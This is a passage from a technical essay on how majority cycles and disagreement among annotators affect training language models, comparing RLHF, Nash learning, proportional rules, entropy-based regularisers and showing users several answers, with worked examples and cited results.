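Surveys give similar results. The American National Election Studies ask respondents to rate politicians on a scale from cold to warm. In three-candidate contests constructed from the 1970 to 2004 ratings, cycles occurred 0.4% of the time. But cycles do exist in large populations. In 2001, Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard documented one in a poll of Danish voters about who should be prime minister.

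Older studies suggest a higher frequency. Adrian Van Deemen summarised 37 of them and counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%. This is probably too high for elections in general, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle. William Gehrlein concluded that cycles should be very rare when a large electorate chooses among a few candidates.

Small groups more often have no Condorcet winner. The Condorcet Internet Voting Service is a free website where anyone can set up a ranked poll. According to *BallotRank*, 26.4% of the service's 22,309 usable polls had no Condorcet winner. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, examined an earlier set of 10,354 non-political polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Polls with many voters may also concern different subjects or offer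 fewer options, but the fall is what we would expect if most of the cycles occurred because there were few voters.

The number of options also matters. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which 15 voters prefer options close to their own position in a space of possible opinions. The chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three options to 59% with 50 options.

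A tie can also leave a contest without a Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports that 86% of contests had a Condorcet winner in a varied collection that includes both elections and Tour de France results. In another 8%, some option was unbeaten but tied with at least one other. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to another, so there must have been a cycle. For a group of contests that ranked cities, the corresponding figures were 37%, 28% and 35%.

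*Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares language models on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, treating performance measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output as voters. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among at least one set of three models. The search covered 20 sets of measures and many sets of models for each subject, and a subject counted if any combination produced a cycle. The result shows how easily cycles turn up when the panel is very small and the search is wide. It does not show how often the best-performing model was a Condorcet winner.

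These figures suggest that there is usually a Condorcet winner when a large population chooses among a few substantively different replies. They don't establish how often a language model's replies would have no Condorcet winner. Political candidates often compete along a left-right line, which makes cycles less likely, but a model's replies may not fall along a single line. Cycles should also be rarer on the many prompts with a plainly correct answer than on questions of taste or values.

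### Why human comparison data rarely show a real cycle

The obvious test would be to look for majority cycles in the comparisons that developers already collect. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions. It tests AI judges for cycles, but not the human labels.

Most of those labels could not have revealed a cycle anyway. More than 95% of the comparisons come from a collection based on discussion sites such as Reddit. Its compilers mostly inferred preferences from the sites' scores. If a later comment had a higher score than an earlier one, they recorded the later comment as preferred. Preferences inferred this way can never form a cycle, because each comment in the cycle would need a higher score than the next. The underlying votes may contain cycles that the scores don't show.

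Data sets that record a direct choice have a different problem. If only one person judges each pair, whether the labels for three options form a cycle is almost no evidence of whether the population's majority preferences do. In the running example, the labels form a cycle 33% of the time. If the first group grew to 51% and the other two were 24.5% each, A would be the Condorcet winner, but the labels would still form a cycle 31% of the time. If everyone were indifferent and chose by tossing a coin, they would form one 25% of the time.

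More judgements of each pair would make the sample majorities more reliable. With 100 randomly chosen people per pair, the majorities in the running example would all be correct about 97% of the time. A close majority needs far more judgements. If 51% of people prefer one response to the other, it takes about 9,600 judgements to have a 97.5% chance that the sample majority is correct. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from three pairs for three responses to 45 pairs for ten.

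Researchers can collect fewer comparisons per prompt if they pool similar prompts, as happens when a preference model is trained on the whole data set. But they then have to assume that opinions divide in the same way on each prompt. If that assumption is wrong, pooling can hide real cycles or create a cycle that no individual prompt contains.

A study could also ask the same people to judge all three pairs. If each person's choices are consistent but the majorities form a cycle, the cycle comes from combining people's preferences. If many people's choices are inconsistent, the cycle may come at least partly from carelessness or from responses that are hard to compare. A study can't separate these explanations if a different person judges each pair.

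### Cycles in the choices of AI judges

Researchers have found cycles more often in AI judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people. Jahan and colleagues took sets of three answers to the same question and had three models compare the answers in each set two at a time. GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle in 4.7% of the tested sets, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. Random choices would form a cycle in 25% of them. All three are older models, and current ones may be more consistent.

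These percentages describe contradictions within one judge, so they are not evidence of how often consistent people with different rankings produce a majority cycle. Some of the contradictions may have trivial causes. Swapping the order of the two answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini-2.5 and Llama-4 by nearly two percentage points, so their choices depend partly on position.

Researchers can repeat a comparison with an AI judge as often as they like, which makes it easier to separate stable contradictions from random variation. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to choose between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks were factual, one was about jokes, and one was about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. The researchers repeated each comparison with four versions of the prompt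 and with the items in both orders.

The test uses a stricter condition than the absence of a majority cycle. If a model prefers A to B and B to C at least half the time each, it should prefer A to C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. A model that compared options by fixed scores with independent random noise would satisfy this condition. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than such noise could explain, and they remained after controls for wording and order. However, the result does not measure how often majority cycles occur, because a model that preferred A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 60% would violate the condition without a cycle.

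Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model draws on several consistent rankings, much as a population contains several groups. When they fitted a mixture of rankings to the choices, the effective number of rankings ranged from one to nearly five. It was one in eight of the 28 combinations, so a mixture cannot explain the violations there. For human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas, the effective number was about 2.6. This suggests that people's moral judgements divide into distinct groups. A cycle could persist in such a population, although a population with several rankings can easily have a Condorcet winner.

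The source of a cycle matters for training because developers often use AI judges instead of human annotators. If an AI judge's preferences among the best responses form a cycle, Nash learning will train the model towards a lottery over those responses, even if every person would choose the same one.

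## Whether a mixed policy represents the people who disagree

When there is no Condorcet winner, Nash learning aims for several answers instead of one, and Liu and colleagues present this as a way of preserving minority preferences. That phrase can mean at least three different things:

- *Variety*: the model gives more than one answer.
- *Inclusion*: everybody's favourite answer has some chance of appearing.
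- *Proportionality*: each answer appears as often as people rank it first, so a view that 25% of people hold gets 25% of the answers.

Liu and colleagues count a policy as preserving diverse preferences if it gives at least two responses positive probability. This standard requires variety among responses but does not refer to groups of people. In the earlier example with four responses and three equal groups, the lottery is mixed and so meets this standard, yet it never gives the response that a third of the people like best. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that Nash equilibria may leave out certain preferences, and they call for refined methods.

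Inclusion is also easy to satisfy if we take it literally. In the running example, RLHF with τ = 0.01 gives C a positive probability, but one so small that no user will ever see C.

Slocum and colleagues use a question about the best way to reduce income inequality to show the appeal of more proportional answers. Suppose 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that answers "a higher minimum wage" 99% of the time does not reflect that range of views.

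### The lottery's weights and the sizes of the groups

In the running example, the lottery passes the tests of variety and inclusion but fails the test of proportionality. The table shows how often each group gets its favourite answer:

| Group's favourite | Share of people | RLHF without a penalty | Lottery | Proportional policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 35% | 100% | 20% | 35% |
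| C | 25% | 0% | 30% | 25% |

B's supporters are the second-largest group, but their answer has the smallest weight in the lottery. C has ten percentage points fewer supporters than B, but its answer appears 50% more often. With three groups in a cycle like this one, the lottery's weights match the group sizes only if all three groups are the same size.

A randomly chosen person gets their favourite 34.5% of the time under both the lottery and the proportional policy. The lottery gives supporters of A and C a higher chance than the proportional policy does, and supporters of B a lower one. Always giving A would raise the average to 40%, but the other 60% of people would never get their favourite.

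The mismatch arises because the lottery's weights are set to make the policy unbeatable, not to measure support. A's weight depends on the margin by which B beats C. Suppose 5% of the population moves from the first group to the second, making the groups 35%, 40% and 25%. A is no longer the most common first choice, but the lottery still selects it 50% of the time because 75% of people still prefer B to C.

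A can even become more likely to win when people rank it lower. Suppose instead that 5% of the population, all from the third group, move A from second place to last, now ranking C over B over A. The majority for A over B shrinks from 65% to 60%, which reduces C's weight. The lottery then chooses A 56% of the time, and B and C 22% each. Social choice theorists call this a failure of *monotonicity*, the principle that moving an option up in someone's ranking should never make it less likely to win.

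### Two answers and a near-tie

A cycle needs at least three responses, so Nash learning does not randomise when a majority prefers one of two responses. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, both Nash learning and RLHF without a penalty always give the majority's answer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start from this case and object that the policy ignores almost half the population. They also object that it is unstable, because a shift in opinion of just over one percentage point makes the policy always give the other answer.

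A KL penalty removes the abrupt switch, but the resulting split depends on the penalty's strength, τ, as well as on opinion. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, Nash learning gives the majority's answer 52.5% of the time when opinion is split 51% to 49%, and 95% of the time when it is split 80% to 20%. With τ of about 0.25, the output would be close to the real shares for moderate splits: a 65% majority would get its answer 65% of the time, and an 80% majority 77% of the time. This match requires a reference policy that gives the two answers equal probability, which is rare in practice.

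Proportionality also conflicts with the main attraction of Nash learning, which is that it always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can do this and also satisfy inclusion. The proof needs only two answers. The majority's answer is the Condorcet winner, so a rule that always chooses it gives the minority's answer zero probability.

In a two-answer dispute, a proportional policy does only slightly worse in pairwise comparisons than a policy that always gives the majority's answer. If a share p of people hold the majority view, always giving their answer beats the proportional policy p · (1.5 − p) of the time. This is 50.5% when p is 51%, and it peaks at 56.25% when p is 75%. In the running example, always giving A beats the proportional policy 52.75% of the time.

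### Proportionality and manipulation as axioms

Kim and colleagues turn these complaints into two axioms, or formal requirements on a rule for choosing policies. The first is *population-proportional alignment*. If a share w of people rank a response first, the policy must give it a probability of at least α · w, where α is positive but may vary between populations. The weakest version of the axiom therefore requires only inclusion, meaning that every response someone ranks first gets a positive probability, while the version with α = 1 requires full proportionality. In the running example, the lottery's α is 0.57, because B gets a probability of 20% and 35% of people rank it first.

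A rule must pass in every population, and the Borda rule and the maximal lottery both fail in some. For example, three responses might have first-choice shares of 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3%, with the supporters of each split evenly on which of the other two they rank second. Then 51% of the population prefer response 1 to response 2, and 50.5% prefer it to response 3. Response 1 also has the highest Borda score, so both rules always choose it and the level is zero.

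The other axiom, *population-bounded manipulability*, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. If a group with share w of the population changes its reported rankings, the probability of its favourite must not exceed γ₁ · w + γ₂, where γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A group can then make its favourite certain only if it is the entire population. The strongest version, with γ₁ = 1, caps the favourite's probability at the group's true share.

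The Borda rule fails because a group can lower the score of its favourite's main rival by misreporting its ranking. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30% of people rank the responses 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 1, 3, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 1 wins with a Borda total of 1.30, ahead of response 2 with 1.20. If the 45% group falsely ranks response 1 last, response 1's total drops to 0.85 and response 2 wins, so a minority has raised its favourite's probability from zero to 100%.

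Maximal lotteries can be manipulated in a different way. In the earlier example with three nearly equal groups, response 1 always wins. Suppose the supporters of response 3 all report that they prefer response 2 to response 1, although they are really divided. This false report by a third of the population creates a cycle in which response 2 beats response 1 by a wide margin, 1 narrowly beats 3, and 3 narrowly beats 2. The lottery then gives response 3 a weight of 94%, because the margin between its two rivals is so wide. That weight approaches 100% as response 1's original lead shrinks.

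The running example offers no such opportunity, because any group that swapped its second and third choices would lower its favourite's probability. The axiom concerns the worst case, and nobody has shown that annotators manipulate lotteries in practice.

### Random dictatorship and what pairwise comparisons leave out

Exact proportionality is the same as picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite. Social choice theorists call this rule *random dictatorship*, because one person decides alone, although everybody has the same chance of being that person. It satisfies both axioms in their strongest forms. It is also *strategyproof*, meaning nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's 1977 result that, if people may have any preferences over three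 or more options, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that never picks something everyone likes less than another option.

Random dictatorship uses only first choices, so it never selects a compromise that everyone ranks second. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* warns that it can also put a majority's weak preferences into effect while doing disproportionate harm to a minority. On the paper's four data sets, the resulting loss of welfare was smaller where the average majority was larger.

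For language models there is a more basic obstacle, because the standard data do not contain first choices. Kim and colleagues show this with two populations:

| Population | Rankings | First choices (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| One | a third each: 1 over 2 over 3; 2 over 1 over 3; 3 over 1 over 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Two | two thirds: 1 over 2 over 3; one third: 3 over 2 over 1 | 67%, 0%, 33% |

In both populations, response 1 beats responses 2 and 3, and response 2 beats response 3, each by two to one. A developer therefore cannot tell the populations apart by collecting more pairwise comparisons. But random dictatorship selects response 2 a third of the time in population one and never in population two, so no method that uses only pairwise preference probabilities can match it in both.

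Public rankings of language models face the same difficulty, since they usually rely on users' votes between pairs of models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes two populations of voters who have different views of six models but produce identical pairwise results, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both populations the same ranking. The paper traces the problem to treating all comparisons as if they came from one average person.

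### A proportional rule for pairwise data

Pairwise comparisons do at least set limits on the first-choice shares. In the running example, everyone who ranks A first must also prefer A to C. Only 40% of people prefer A to C, so at most 40% can rank A first. In general, a response's first-choice share cannot exceed its lowest preference probability against any rival. Kim and colleagues call this limit u and propose giving each response a probability proportional to it:

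π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z), where u(y) is the lowest value of P(y over z) for any other response z.

The limits for A, B and C are 40%, 35% and 25%. They add up to 100%, so the rule gives the proportional policy. The first-choice shares must also add up to 100%, and none can exceed its limit, so each share must equal its limit. The comparisons therefore determine the first-choice shares in this case, although they don't in general.

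For the two populations with identical comparisons, the limits are 67%, 33% and 33%, and the rule gives the three responses 50%, 25% and 25%. This is a compromise, because the two populations cannot be distinguished from the comparisons. In population one, response 1 gets more than its share and the others get three quarters of theirs. In population two, responses 1 and 3 get three quarters of their shares, and response 2 gets 25% although nobody ranks it first.

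The three quarters comes from a general guarantee that every response gets at least its first-choice share divided by the sum of the limits, which is 4/3 here. A developer can calculate the guarantee from the comparisons without knowing who belongs to which group. With only two responses, the sum is always 1, so the rule is exactly proportional, and a 51% to 49% split of opinion produces a 51% to 49% policy.

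The guarantee can be weak when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons can guarantee a level above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of responses. If every comparison among 100 responses is an exact tie, for example, the safest policy gives each response 1% of the time. But half the population might rank one response first while the other half ranks it last, in which case a response with 50% support is given only 1% of the time. The guaranteed level averaged 0.34 in less extreme simulations with 20 responses, where 1,000 people's rankings were scattered around a common ranking.

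The rule also satisfies the manipulability axiom. A group has no reason to hide its favourite and can gain only by rearranging the responses below it. Rearranging them cannot raise the favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 or, by the more precise bound, u / (u + 1 − w). In the running example, each group's limit equals its share, so the more precise bound also equals the share and no group can gain.

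Kim and colleagues compare the rules as follows:

| Rule | Monotonic | Proportional at some level | Bounded manipulability | Computable from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda rule (RLHF) | yes | no | no | yes |
| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | no | no | no | yes |
| Random dictatorship | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Their rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All four also satisfy a version of Pareto efficiency, which means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy gives the preferred response at least as often as the other.

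The rule can give an answer more probability when it appears in several wordings, a weakness that the table does not cover. This matters for language models because they can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose the candidates in the running example are four wordings of A, one of B and one of C, and people are indifferent between the wordings of A. Each wording of A still has a limit of 40%, so the limits now add up to 220%. The rule gives A 73% of the time in total, B 16% and C 11%. Random dictatorship would still give A 40% in total, and the lottery would still give it 50%. A developer using the rule would therefore first have to group responses by meaning.

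### Trading proportionality for majority support

For developers who want to lean towards the majority, Kim and colleagues multiply each limit by an exponential factor, which makes the probability proportional to u(y) · e^(β · u(y)). With β = 0 this is the original rule. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest limit, which is the one whose worst result in any comparison is least bad. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is always that response, because it is the only one that wins more than half the time against every rival. The effect of β on two of the examples is:

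| β | Running example (A, B, C) | Two answers split 51% to 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40%, 35%, 25% | 51%, 49% |
| 1 | 42%, 35%, 23% | 51.5%, 48.5% |
| 10 | 60%, 32%, 8% | 56%, 44% |
| 100 | 99.4%, 0.6%, almost 0% | 88%, 12% |

For large β, the rule settles the cycle in favour of A, the response with the narrowest defeat, and so abandons mixing.

Applying the rule to a language model requires estimating each response's limit without comparing the response to every possible rival. Kim and colleagues do this in two phases. First, they train a network to find the rival that a given response to a prompt does worst against. Then they train the language model towards the policy that the resulting estimates imply. By their account, the method takes about as much compute as RLHF.

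### Tests of the proportional rule

The first experiment used no language model. Kim and colleagues took 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens data set and drew 100,000 comparisons from them in each of 50 runs. They measured how often each method's choice beat a film drawn at random. They also measured each method's proportionality level, which is the lowest ratio, across all films, of the probability the method gives a film to the share of people who ranked that film first.

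| Method | Win rate | Proportionality level |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule, β = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional rule, largest β | 77.8% | 0 |

At β = 0, every film had at least about half the probability justified by its number of supporters. This was better than the guaranteed fraction of 0.26, calculated from the average limit of 0.189. However, the win rate was 18 percentage points lower. This measure favours RLHF because a film's win rate against a random film is essentially its Borda score, which RLHF maximises.

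A group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under the proportional rule with β = 1. Nash learning was therefore much less vulnerable to manipulation than RLHF on real preferences, even though both fail the axiom.

The second set of experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. One data set covered favourite colours, with ten options and preferences from 1,000 simulated people. Two others used 52,000 general instructions and an invented population split 80% to 20%. In one, the majority wanted answers that a child could follow and the minority wanted answers for a PhD student. In the other, the majority wanted a friendly tone and the minority an unfriendly one. The comparison method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the win rates are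 against the model before fine-tuning.

| Data | Method | Win rate | Proportionality level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | β = 0 | 61.6% | 0.088 |
| | β = 1 | 84.3% | 0.0003 |
| | DPO | 85.7% | 0.000 |
| Expertise | β = 0 | 76.1% | 0.143 |
| | β = 1 | 76.4% | 0.127 |
| | DPO | 77.0% | 0.132 |
| Style | β = 0 | 84.0% | 0.501 |
| | β = 1 | 85.3% | 0.364 |
| | DPO | 84.8% | 0.379 |

The rule beat DPO on proportionality each time at β = 0, but its scores were low. The trained model did worse than a model that named all ten colours equally often, which would have scored at least 0.1 because no colour can have more than 100% of the first choices. With only two kinds of answer, the rule should in theory score 1, but the trained models scored 0.14 and 0.50. On the expertise data, the rule's advantage over DPO was about 0.01.

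Kim and colleagues describe their experiments as initial evidence. They used GPT-4.1 to classify answers, and suggest that noise in the classification made the results for general instructions less clear. Their training also included a KL penalty, which pulls the model away from the proportional target. They did not train a language model with Nash learning for comparison, because it needs new responses during training and their data set was fixed in advance. The experiments support the rule much better than they support the method for training a language model on it.

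### A regulariser that matches the reward model

Xiao, Li and colleagues keep the reward model and change the penalty. They aim for the matching policy described earlier, in which each response's probability is proportional to e^(r(y)). This policy reproduces the population's split when there are two responses, and it gives the first-choice shares when there are more than two if people's rankings follow the Luce model. They want it only for prompts that call for an opinion or a preference, since a question with one correct answer should get that answer.

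To find the right penalty, they look for a function R of the policy's own probabilities such that maximising the average of r(y) + R(π(y)) produces the target. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another must not change the total, so

r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y) · R′(π(y))

must be the same for every response. Under the target policy, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives

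R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left-hand side is the derivative of π · R(π), so integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same total to every policy, so they have no effect. Only −log π matters, and its average is the policy's entropy. The solution therefore replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus with weight exactly 1. This is equivalent to RLHF with τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy. Xiao, Li and colleagues also show that swapping the KL divergence for another common measure of distance from the reference does not remove the reference policy's influence.

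Applied directly to language models, this *preference matching* objective can make them produce gibberish. Its entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over all possible strings of tokens, and nearly all of those strings are meaningless. The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is high when a model gives the tokens in its own responses low probabilities. The small OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 2,344 after this training and about 7 after standard RLHF. For the larger Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48.

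The proposed remedy applies the entropy bonus only to responses that the reference policy gives with a probability above a threshold, and keeps the usual KL penalty for the rest. In theory, responses above the threshold then have the right probabilities relative to one another. In the experiments, this *conditional* version reduced the average divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so most of the gap remained.

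The same training also increased the average length of Llama-2-7B's responses from 108 to 254 tokens and reduced the entropy of its outputs from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new term rewards entropy. The model moved closer to the reward model's preferences between pairs of texts, but its text did not become more varied by that measure.

### Soft Preference Learning

*Soft Preference Learning* is the name that Slocum and colleagues give to their proposal, mentioned earlier, of splitting the KL penalty in two. It maximises

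average score + τ₁ · entropy − τ₂ · cross-entropy,

where the cross-entropy is the average of −log π₀(y) over the policy's responses. It is large if the policy often gives responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Standard RLHF is the special case in which τ₁ and τ₂ are equal. If a share p of people prefer y to the only alternative, the best policy gives y a probability proportional to

π₀(y)^(τ₂/τ₁) · p^(1/τ₁).

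With τ₁ = 1, the population's split enters the formula unchanged, and τ₂ controls how much the reference policy distorts it. Take the earlier case in which 80% of people prefer y but the reference policy gives it only 10% of the time:

| τ₁ (entropy) | τ₂ (reference) | How often the model gives y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.999% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 76% |
| 1 | 0 | 80% |

Standard RLHF produces the first two rows. No single τ reliably gives 80%, because the τ needed depends on the reference policy. The last row is the preference matching objective. Soft Preference Learning with τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = 0.1 comes close to it while keeping some protection against gibberish.

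Slocum and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct with τ₂ = 0.1 and several values of τ₁. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures, such as how far 16 responses to the same prompt disagree logically. In all nine pairings, the method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising the temperature of a DPO model. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities for each token, which soon produces non-words, whereas the entropy bonus applies to whole responses.

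However, the best results came from values of τ₁ between the standard and proportional settings, because quality fell as τ₁ approached 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data may be partly responsible. Annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in the study's data set, and much of that disagreement is probably error rather than a difference in values. Leaning towards the majority then corrects mistakes, as a vote would. A developer who wants to represent real disagreement first has to distinguish it from error, which can't be done with a single judgement of each pair.

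Both entropy methods also give more probability to an answer that can be worded in more ways. If people are evenly divided between two answers, and the model can express one in four equally good ways and the other in only one, the target policy gives the answer with four wordings 80% of the time.

### What happens to these remedies in a cycle

Both methods assume that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences, as Slocum and colleagues state in their proof for more than two responses. No Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a cycle, so when preferences are cyclic, the policy has no correct distribution to match. Training still produces a distribution. In the running example, preference matching gives the same policy as RLHF at τ = 1 with a uniform reference policy. This policy gives B a higher probability than A, although more people rank A first and 65% prefer A to B.

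For the two populations with identical comparisons, preference matching gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 50%, 31% and 19%. In population two, response 2 is nobody's favourite but appears more often than response 3, which a third of the people rank first. This example has no cycle, so matching the reward model can fail to represent first choices even without one.

Changing the game instead of the reward does not obviously help, given Shi and colleagues' impossibility result. But the share of people who like each answer best is well defined even when there is a cycle. A developer could measure these shares by showing people several substantively different answers at once and asking which they like best. Comparisons of two answers leave this information out.

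## Giving users several answers to choose from

A system can show several answers and let each user pick the one they prefer, which avoids the choice between one fixed answer and a lottery. In the career example, showing A, B and C together would give everyone their favourite. But most prompts have far more possible answers than anyone will read, so the developer still has to decide which few to show.

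### The best guarantee for k answers

In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) compare a model that draws k answers independently from its policy with a rival model that gives one. The k answers win with a user who likes at least one of them at least as much as the rival's answer. Ties count as wins because a user who already has the rival's answer gains nothing by switching to the rival. Cai and Zheng judge a policy by its lowest win rate against any rival.

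For every k, there is provably a policy that gives users k answers to choose from and wins at least k/(k+1) of the time against every rival. This minimum is 67% for two answers, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

No method can guarantee more in general. Suppose people rank a huge number of responses at random. Whichever k responses the model shows, any other response has a 1/(k+1) chance of being a given user's favourite among the k + 1. With enough responses, the rival can always find one that the model hardly ever shows.

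Cai and Zheng show that k/(k+1) is achievable by extending the preference game to k + 1 players. Each player chooses a policy and draws one response from it. A random user then gives a point to the response they strictly prefer to all the others, and nobody scores if two players tie for best. By a standard theorem, this game has an equilibrium in which all the players use the same policy. At most one of them can score, and their chances are equal, so each scores at most 1/(k+1) of the time. No response can beat all k draws from this policy more often than that, because a player would then gain by switching to it.

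In *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*, Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) independently proved the same guarantee for people with fixed rankings, using the minimax theorem. They call such a policy a *stable lottery*. When k = 1, a stable lottery is a maximal lottery.

### Why drawing again from a Nash policy may not help

Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Nash learning settles on the majority's answer, so a second draw only repeats it. A policy that gives each answer half the time shows both answers in half of all pairs of draws, and each answer appears in 75% of pairs. The win rates with two draws are:

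| Policy | Against the majority's favourite | Against the minority's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 100% | 51% |
| Half and half | 87.3% | 87.8% |

The half-and-half policy, for example, loses to the majority's favourite only when a majority user sees the minority's answer twice, which happens in 51% × 25%, or 12.75%, of cases. The Nash policy would still win only 51% of the time against the minority's favourite after a hundred draws. Because the majority can be arbitrarily close to half, Cai and Zheng conclude that repeated sampling from a Nash policy cannot guarantee a win rate much above 50%.

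Part of this gap comes from how ties count. If a tie counts as half a win, the Nash policy wins 50% of the time in its worst case and the half-and-half policy wins 62%. Nash learning normally uses this rule in training too, but Cai and Zheng write its training objective with ties as full wins. Under their rule, the best policy for a single draw would be a 51% to 49% mixture, which wins at least 75% of the time. Their negative result therefore applies to Nash learning as developers normally define it, but not to the formula in their paper.

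When there are two answers and a share p of people prefer the first, the equilibrium policy of the larger game gives the answers in the ratio p^(1/k) to (1 − p)^(1/k), where k is the number of draws each user sees. For an 80% to 20% split, it gives the popular answer 67% of the time when users see two draws and 57% when they see five. RLHF with a uniform reference policy produces the same probabilities at τ = k. The mixture is more even than the split in preferences because the less popular answer only has to appear once among the k draws to satisfy the people who want it.

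Nash learning does better in the running example, where its target is already a mixture. With two draws, the win rates are:

| Policy (A, B, C) | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF without a penalty (0%, 100%, 0%) | 35% | 100% | 75% |
| Maximal lottery (50%, 20%, 30%) | 89% | 74% | 79% |
| Three-player equilibrium (38%, 34%, 28%) | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The lottery's worst result, 74%, exceeds the general guarantee of 67%. The equilibrium improves on the lottery mainly by giving B more often, and ranks the answers in the same order as their group sizes.

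But even when there is a cycle, extra draws from the lottery may stop helping. In the earlier example with four responses and three equal groups, the lottery never gives response 4, which one group likes best. That group always prefers a rival that gives response 4, so the win rate against that rival cannot exceed 67%, however many answers the model draws.

### Condorcet winning sets

Independent draws sometimes show the user the same answer twice, which happens 34% of the time at the three-player equilibrium. Always showing two different answers, with suitable probabilities for each pair, could raise the guaranteed win rate from 82% to 89%. In an example from Charikar, Tan and colleagues, people rank many options in order around a circle, each person starting at a different point. Pairs from opposite sides of the circle win about 75% of the time, while independent draws cannot guarantee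 more than about 67%. But training a model to choose whole sets is harder, because m possible responses produce m^k possible sequences of k answers.

A system could also show every user the same set of answers. In 2011, the voting theorists Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine proposed a standard for such sets. In a *Condorcet winning set*, no majority prefers the same outside option to every option in the set. Any two answers in the running example form one. If the system always shows A and B, only the 25% who rank C first would rather have C.

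Charikar, Vetta and colleagues (2024), in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority*, proved that every election has a Condorcet winning set of at most six options. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A Few Good Choices*, reduced the bound to five. Some elections need three, so the smallest size that always works is three, four or five.

We can make the standard stricter or looser by replacing the majority with any share α. A set is *α-undominated* if, for each option outside the set, fewer than α of the voters prefer that option to every member of the set. The table compares the guarantees for fixed and random sets. Each figure is an upper limit on the share of voters who prefer any one outside option to every member of the set, so lower is better.

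| Answers shown | Fixed set: proved limit | Fixed set: no method can guarantee less than | Random set: best possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 62% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 53% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 47% | 33% | 17% |

Randomising still helps when users see several answers, because a rival cannot predict which answers a random set will leave out and target those. However, a particular user may see a set that lacks the answer they want.

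Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a short proof that there is always a set of five options such that no majority prefers any one outside option to all five. The proof uses a probability distribution over the options, which always exists, such that for any given option, at most 33% of voters prefer it to more than 67% of the distribution. If five options are drawn independently from this distribution, the chance that all five fall in the bottom 67% of a given voter's ranking of it is at most 0.67⁵, or about 13.5%. So for some set of five, at most about 13.5% of voters rank all five that low. A voter who prefers an outside option to the whole set must either be in this group or prefer that option to more than 67% of the distribution, which at most 33% of voters do. Together these groups make up less than 47% of voters,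 which is not a majority.

### Several reward models instead of one

Choosing a good set of answers requires knowing something about how opinions differ. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose learning this from the comparisons by training several reward models, each with a weight. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer that response. Developers don't need to sort annotators into groups or know which annotator made which judgement.

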